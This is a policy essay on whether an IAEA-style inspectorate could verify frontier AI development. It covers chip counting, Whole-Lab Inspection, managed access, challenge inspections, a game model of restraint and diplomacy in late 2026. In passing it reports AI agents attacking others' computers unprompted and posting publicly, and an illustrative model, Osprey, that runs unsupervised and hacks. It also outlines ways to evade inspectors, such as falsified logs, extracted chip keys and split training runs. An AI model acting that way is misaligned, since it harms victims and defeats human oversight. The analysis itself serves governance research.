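Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that methods like the IAEA's would fail because AI is essentially software, with uses everywhere, whereas nuclear weapons require special materials that inspectors can detect even in tiny traces. They also thought there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do. They suggest drug regulation as a model instead and, internationally, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

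The point about evidence has weakened since 2023. AI agents have now attacked strangers' computers without anyone telling them to, although the harm was far smaller than that of a nuclear bomb. The point about software remains serious. Nuclear accounting works because stealing 9 kg of plutonium leaves the plant 9 kg short. Northgate would still have Osprey's weights after somebody copied them, so even a perfect inventory of its files would not reveal the theft.

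Training is easier to watch, because a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Miles Brundage, who also led the work on auditing frontier developers, thinks the supply of chips is much easier to monitor than nuclear supply chains. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* attributes this to there being only one TSMC, which manufactures advanced chips, and one ASML, which makes machines for producing them.

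Inspectors could define a significant quantity of chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about 13,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. But the number of chips needed would keep falling, while 8 kg of plutonium will be about as dangerous in ten years as it is now. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, about 3,200 chips would be enough two years later. A developer trying to evade the limit could also use fewer chips for longer.

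Counting chips would not show what they were being used for, because a chip training a dangerous model looks the same as one training a harmless model. By contrast, a stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% is suspicious in itself, because the reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to only 4.5%.

Baker proposes building a checking mechanism into the chips, so that inspectors could confirm that a training run had followed the rules without seeing the developer's code or data. This still needs research. Baker estimates that, if the research succeeds, inspecting data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspection or less. Baker also points out that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and recommends that governments start with a limited system for AI that they could quickly expand. This advice is sensible, but it mainly concerns training, and someone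 with a stolen or published model can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train.

Private companies run most of Japan's nuclear power stations, and Japan's government has to make sure that they let IAEA inspectors in. Northgate's government could accept the same duty. This weakens another common objection, that the IAEA deals with states while private companies build AI. Commercial secrets are a bigger difference, because Northgate's training methods would be worth far more to a rival than the layout of a standard reactor would be to another power company.

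### Twenty-four tools

Arguments about whether AI needs its own IAEA tend to treat the agency as a single package. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, instead took 24 of its tools and looked for an equivalent of each, both for developing models and for computing power. Krawec judged how hard each would be technically, whether it needed international cooperation, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start. Three examples show how much the results vary:

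| IAEA tool | How the agency uses it | AI version | Feasibility now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source database | Software gathers news, research papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check them | A public database of model releases, leaks, research and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting | Countries share more than they have to, such as extra trade data | Developers publish more about incidents, audits and attempts to break their models | Medium |
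| Physical inventory | Each plant lists all its nuclear material | Developers or data centre operators confidentially list all their hardware | Low |

The ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, and in these three cases the easiest tool would reveal the least about a company with something to hide. That tool is the database, which independent researchers could build without anyone's consent. It might well have helped with the German wiki, where OpenAI's agents were posting in public, but it would not have uncovered Osprey's first hacking score.

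Physical inventories, by contrast, are the foundation of nuclear safeguards. Krawec rates the AI equivalent low mainly because no international body has the power to demand it. A national government could demand an inventory from data centres on its own territory much sooner, so this obstacle depends partly on whether the inspecting body is national or international.

Krawec also recommends combining public sources, voluntary disclosures and outside checks such as inspections, because the IAEA gets much of its confidence from comparing different kinds of information. North Korea's declaration, for example, looked plausible until inspectors compared it with their samples and the satellite photographs.

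### When the facts are not enough

Wasil and Brundage both see value in an IAEA for AI, but neither thinks it would be enough. Wasil argues that a trusted inspectorate can give governments facts they would otherwise lack, but that an agreement lasts only while the major powers support it. That may be acceptable for AI, because the agreement would only have to last until researchers learn how to build very advanced systems safely.

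Brundage thinks that countries already share some aims, such as keeping AI under control and making it hard to use for biological weapons. They could agree on minimum standards and check everyone who has very large amounts of computing power. That would reassure each country that its rivals were at least meeting those standards. But inspection can't settle what to do about a country that rejects the rules. Brundage observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, and "bombs are still falling".

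Some facts are also much harder to establish than others. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment fairly well, but they could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed on whether they had. Brundage expects the same problem with AI. An inspectorate could probably track the ten largest data centres, but tracking the largest hundred would be much harder. It might also fail to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature because it was slowing down automated research.

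Finally, governments may have less time to respond to a violation involving AI than to a nuclear one. The 2015 deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, leaving time to negotiate if it broke the rules. Brundage suggests that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or even minutes, though others may take months. Monthly visits would be too infrequent to stop a change that takes an hour, so inspectors would need to monitor developers continuously, probably with the help of AI auditors that rival governments were willing to trust. Nobody yet knows how feasible that is.

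## Could an international inspectorate work?

Foreign inspectors could probably check the developers and large data centres that a country declares, if the country lets them in. No treaty yet obliges the United States or China, where most frontier developers are based, to admit them.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports three reasons why researchers want international rules as well as national ones. Harm from AI can cross borders. AI chips pass through a global supply chain, so one government would struggle to check them alone. And competing states may neglect safety.

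Competition is the hardest of these problems for a national inspectorate. Suppose American inspectors stop Northgate from letting its model, Osprey, run AI research without supervision. If a Chinese developer carries on, Americans still face the danger and may also lose their lead. Fortune (2026) describes a long-held belief that a pause would help China in this way. The article covers a July letter in which AI companies' employees asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports that more than a thousand people signed the letter and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed its message.

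### Who would inspect whom?

The gentlest design is an inspectorate that checks governments. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries' regulation of AI, much as the UN's aviation agency checks how well countries oversee their airlines. If the American regulator ignored Osprey's open internet connection, the organisation could refuse to certify the United States. Other members would then be expected to stop importing goods made with American AI, although they might well hesitate.

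Belfield's agency would monitor companies as well as national regulators, and would try remote checks on chips before sending anyone into a data centre. Like the IAEA, it would also help its members benefit from the technology.

Scholefield and colleagues would instead link national bodies such as UK AISI in a network that audits developers and can pause development. The network would have trained staff from the start, but it would need more legal power than UK AISI has at home.

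Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California propose a much stricter system. They think nobody should build superintelligence until it can be done safely, so they want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict large training runs and dangerous research while keeping today's AI available. Verification is central to their plan because the members would not trust each other.

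*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a worked example from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER bill. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building under continuous monitoring. If any state, including a non-member, seemed to be building superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes.

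The draft describes its numbers as guesses. Other proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

OpenAI's idea is much looser. In May 2026 the company supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses, but the article doesn't mention inspectors.

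Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, propose "Whole-Lab Inspection", under which the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's AI companies without setting up an international agency.

| Design | Who inspects | What they inspect | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager's organisation | International body | National regulators | Members refuse imports made with uncertified AI |
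| Belfield's agency | International body | National regulators, companies and, later, data centres | Members stop exporting advanced chips to the country |
| Draft treaty | New international agency | All but the smallest groups of AI chips, and suspected secret sites | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| Whole-Lab Inspection | The United States and China | Each other's frontier developers and data centres | Chip export controls or sabotage |
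| OpenAI's proposal | Nobody, as reported | Nothing, as reported | None reported |

### Whole-Lab Inspection, step by step

Many people who doubt that a slowdown could work assume that it would need new technology, such as the built-in chip checks that Baker proposes. Even then, a determined government might fake the results, for example by extracting a chip's cryptographic keys. Choussat and Khoja think governments can avoid this problem by letting inspectors see almost everything. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

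1. **The two governments agree on limits.** They might ban AI systems from running AI research on their own, or restrict post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model particular skills.
2. **Each sends inspectors to the other's developers.** Chinese inspectors at Northgate would get passes to its offices and data centres. They could also read its internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. American inspectors would get the same access in China.
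3. **The inspectors look for forbidden work.** They would start with the jobs that use the most computing power, ask engineers what the jobs are for, and have AI tools search the rest of the records. They could also check how long Osprey works without supervision and whether it can start a training run.
4. **They look for hidden projects.** Chip makers would hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors would compare these with the chips at declared sites, and use satellite images and electricity records as a further check.
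5. **Each government keeps a way to retaliate.** If China withdrew access, the United States could cut off chip supplies or sabotage Chinese training runs, and China could do the same to the United States.

The second step is less demanding than it sounds because, according to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log every job. A company could falsify its logs, but it would struggle to keep hundreds of engineers' messages, code and answers consistent with them. The claim that this needs no new technology is therefore fairly convincing for large training runs at declared companies.

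The case for an international inspectorate is less convincing for subtler violations. OpenAI's own staff did not understand the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, and foreign inspectors would know the systems less well. They would also have to decide whether a job that improves Osprey's programming is ordinary product work or forbidden research, which may look much the same.

An inspectorate could also miss hidden projects. Suppose sales records show that a country has five million advanced chips, but the records are wrong by 2%. A secret programme could then have 100,000 chips, nearly eight times as many as it would need for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A single site of that size would use over 100 megawatts of electricity, so satellites might well find it, but eight smaller sites would be harder to spot. Smuggling would make the records less accurate.

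Choussat and Khoja accept that inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argue that rival states can steal most of them anyway. Employees change jobs, companies share discoveries widely among their own staff, and spies can bribe insiders or hack the network. The loss from inspections would therefore be smaller than it first appears, though probably not small, because an inspector could ask an engineer to explain a file that a spy may only get a copy of. The country with the better models would also give away more than it learned. In September the White House did not want even British testers to see new American models before its own review, so it would presumably need a serious scare before letting Chinese inspectors read the code.

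### Thirty inspectors at a factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted each other's inspectors during the Cold War. Their 1987 treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

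The factory at Votkinsk was still making a legal long-range missile, the SS-25, part of which closely resembled part of the SS-20. The Americans therefore measured vehicles and X-rayed the missile canisters to check what was inside. They did not need to go into the workshops or learn how to build the missile.

This is very different from Whole-Lab Inspection, where the inspectors would have to understand the work itself. A closer equivalent for AI would be watching a data centre from the outside. The draft treaty suggests limiting the speed of the connections between chips, so that a site could run existing models but could not easily train a large new one. Inspectors could then check cables and network equipment without reading anybody's code. These checks would suit data centres that only serve customers, but could not show whether Northgate was breaking a rule about its research.

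The missile treaty also shows what can happen after inspectors leave. Its inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, the two sides never settled the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

Two countries can manage this kind of mutual inspection, but it becomes unwieldy with many members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 arrangements for checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors about ten times as often as two-party treaties did. An institution's findings are also harder to dismiss as one rival's accusation against another. The United States and China might therefore sensibly start with mutual inspection and add an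 agency when other countries join.

### The inspection that nobody requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can demand a **challenge inspection** of any site in another member's territory. The accused country has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, even though several accused Syria of keeping and using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013.

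A country that demands an inspection may have to reveal how its spies found the site, and it will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. The accused country may also demand an inspection in return. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that countries tend not to use challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. Some of Syria's accusers relied instead on fact-finding missions by the convention's own staff, which avoided the formal challenge.

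The AI draft treaty would make challenge inspections harder to start in one way, because a majority of its 15-member council would have to approve each one. Eight votes against would block it. Once the council approved an inspection, the accused country would have only 24 hours to open the site. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors, which could cause delay unless they had agreed on a list beforehand.

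Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let data trigger some inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. An unexplained jump in a data centre's power use, for example, could prompt an inspection. This is a good way around governments' reluctance to accuse each other, but the triggers would have to be accurate. If a country had 300 large data centres and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm every month, inspectors would make about 36 unnecessary visits a year. The draft treaty would allow only 20 challenge inspections per country.

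### How a host can protect its secrets

The chemical weapons negotiators addressed secrecy through **managed access**, which lets a country limit what inspectors see as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer their concern in another way. The host country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present, so inspectors do not learn what else the factory makes. It can also let inspectors choose a random sample of rooms to enter instead of opening the whole building.

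Some of these methods would work at an AI company. Northgate could let inspectors into its data centre but cover the equipment it designed itself. It could show them how many chips each job used and for how long, while hiding customers' names. But logging off the computers would make the visit nearly pointless, because most of the evidence is on them.

A random sample can easily miss a violation confined to one job. Suppose Northgate ran 1,000 jobs last month and inspectors may open 100. If ten small jobs broke the rules, the inspectors would have about a 65% chance of opening at least one of them. If the only violation was a single huge training run, their chance of opening it would be 10%. Inspectors should therefore be able to open all the largest jobs and a random sample of the rest. Northgate could still try to split a large run into small jobs, so inspectors would also need to see which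 jobs exchanged data.

For the most sensitive work, the draft treaty would let the agency rerun a declared job at its own facility and compare the results. That would catch a false description, but Northgate would have to trust the agency with its code. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that trusted and confidential ways to check claims could reduce the danger of an AI arms race. But methods that hide more from inspectors also depend more on technology that Whole-Lab Inspection was meant to avoid.

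### When does inspection make restraint stable?

A simple model shows why each side fears that the other will cheat. Suppose the United States and China can each hold back dangerous AI research or race ahead with it. The numbers in each cell are invented values for the outcome, the first for the United States and the second for China.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
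| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back.

Now suppose inspectors have a chance *d* of catching a cheat early, after which the other side races too and the cheat gets only 1. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 5 − 4*d*, on average. Restraint is stable if

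3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*

so inspectors need at least a 50% chance of catching the cheat. The required chance depends heavily on the other assumptions:

| Situation | Value of cheating if nobody notices | Value if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| The cheat also faces heavy sanctions | 5 | −3 | 25% |
| Winning the race brings lasting military dominance | 20 | 1 | 89% |
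| The other side learns too late to catch up | 5 | 4 | Impossible |
| Racing is dangerous even for the winner | 2 | 1 | None |

Inspection works best when cheating brings only a modest gain and the other side can respond quickly. It fails if a few weeks' lead is enough to win, because even perfect inspectors would report the cheating too late. False alarms also weaken the incentive for restraint. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest state 20% of the time, and both sides then raced, restraint would be worth only 2.6, and the required chance of detection in the basic case would rise to 60%.

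Choussat and Khoja think the real situation is close to the last row. They argue that mass unemployment, terrorism and rogue AI agents would hurt both countries wherever the technology came from. If both governments believed this, neither would want to race alone, and inspectors would mainly reassure each that the other was not racing. On these numbers, each government would still race if it thought the other probably would. If either government believes that a controllable superintelligence would let it dominate the other, inspection has to be nearly perfect. The disagreement is largely about how dangerous AI is to the country that builds it, and better inspectors alone cannot settle that.

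### Secrets, fairness and rivalry

Military work is the most serious problem for any of these designs. The same data centre may serve both Northgate's customers and the army, which will not want Chinese inspectors to see how it uses Osprey. The government could move military work to separate sites, but if inspectors could not enter them, the forbidden research could move there too.

Trager doubts that major powers would accept such limits. In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, published in 2023, he said that major powers have never agreed to limit a technology that they consider very important to their security and cannot replace with another weapon. The 1987 missile treaty is consistent with his claim, because both sides kept long-range missiles that could reach many of the same targets. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons gives little more reason for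 optimism, because it had no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it.

Countries without frontier developers complain instead that they would carry burdens for a danger they did not create. Under the draft treaty, a university in Kenya with $600,000 worth of chips would have to keep them in a declared building, and its government would have to update the register every 90 days. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have five reserved seats on the agency's council, while all other countries would compete for the other ten. The permanent members would have no veto, which is fairer than the Security Council's own rules. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it thought the treaty discriminated between countries, and it later built nuclear weapons.

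A higher threshold would remove much of the burden, and members could also get something in return. Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy told CyberScoop that most states are enthusiastic about the IAEA because it helps them with uses such as radiotherapy and nuclear power. In 2023 he doubted that countries would need similar help to benefit from AI. His doubt looks weaker since June 2026, when an American order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models without warning. A guarantee of access might now be very valuable to a country like Kenya.

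In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". This objection applies more strongly to a UN agency than to a treaty with one rival. Ronald Reagan did not support world government, but he signed the missile treaty that let Soviet inspectors live in Utah. An American president could similarly present mutual inspection as a way to watch China.

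In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang of China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised cooperation and wider access to AI, particularly for developing countries, rather than inspection of developers. The United States would have little reason to join a body based in Shanghai, just as China would have little reason to join the US-led body that OpenAI suggested. Mutual inspection avoids the question of leadership because each side has the same rights.

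### The diplomacy of late 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 23 November to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He was speaking in Barbados at the end of an AI safety summit, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported.

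The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also asked for common ways to evaluate and verify risks. An inspectorate could be part of this, but so could a much weaker arrangement in which countries only exchange test results.

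At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of chips that poorer countries could share. These pools would also make inspection easier, since a few large sites are simpler to monitor than many small ones. But a strict agency might stop a country from using its share as it wished, so Mottley's aim would be hard to reconcile with the draft treaty.

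Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France had hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, faster warnings about serious incidents, and confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to keep mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The text gives nobody a right to enter a company, and it commits developers to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves Northgate plenty of room to refuse.

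Published versions of the Paris declaration on AI safety and security differ in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and leaves the declaration open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not.

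The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. The declaration therefore has support from some of the companies that would be inspected, but it lacks support from the two governments that could give inspectors access, which matters more. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth.

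Less than a week later, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Members of such an agreement might share records of where chips go, which could eventually help an inspectorate. For now, though, the agreement is meant to guard against China, and mutual inspection would need China as a partner.

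Britain hopes to make progress in 2027, when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The prime minister told President Macron that AI would be at the top of the agenda and that Britain would seek to advance international standards, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). In an answer of 27 November, published in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister promised details after the G20's Miami summit.

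The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry into AI security risks in October (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who said they had left over safety concerns, and then questioned four large developers. The committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth*, describes a "window of opportunity" for Britain to lead internationally.

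Any convention Britain proposed would need the United States and China to agree to much more than either accepted in Paris. Shared definitions of a serious incident would be a realistic start, and countries could adopt them without admitting inspectors. Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks drag on, they could therefore delay powers that Parliament could give British inspectors without other countries' consent.
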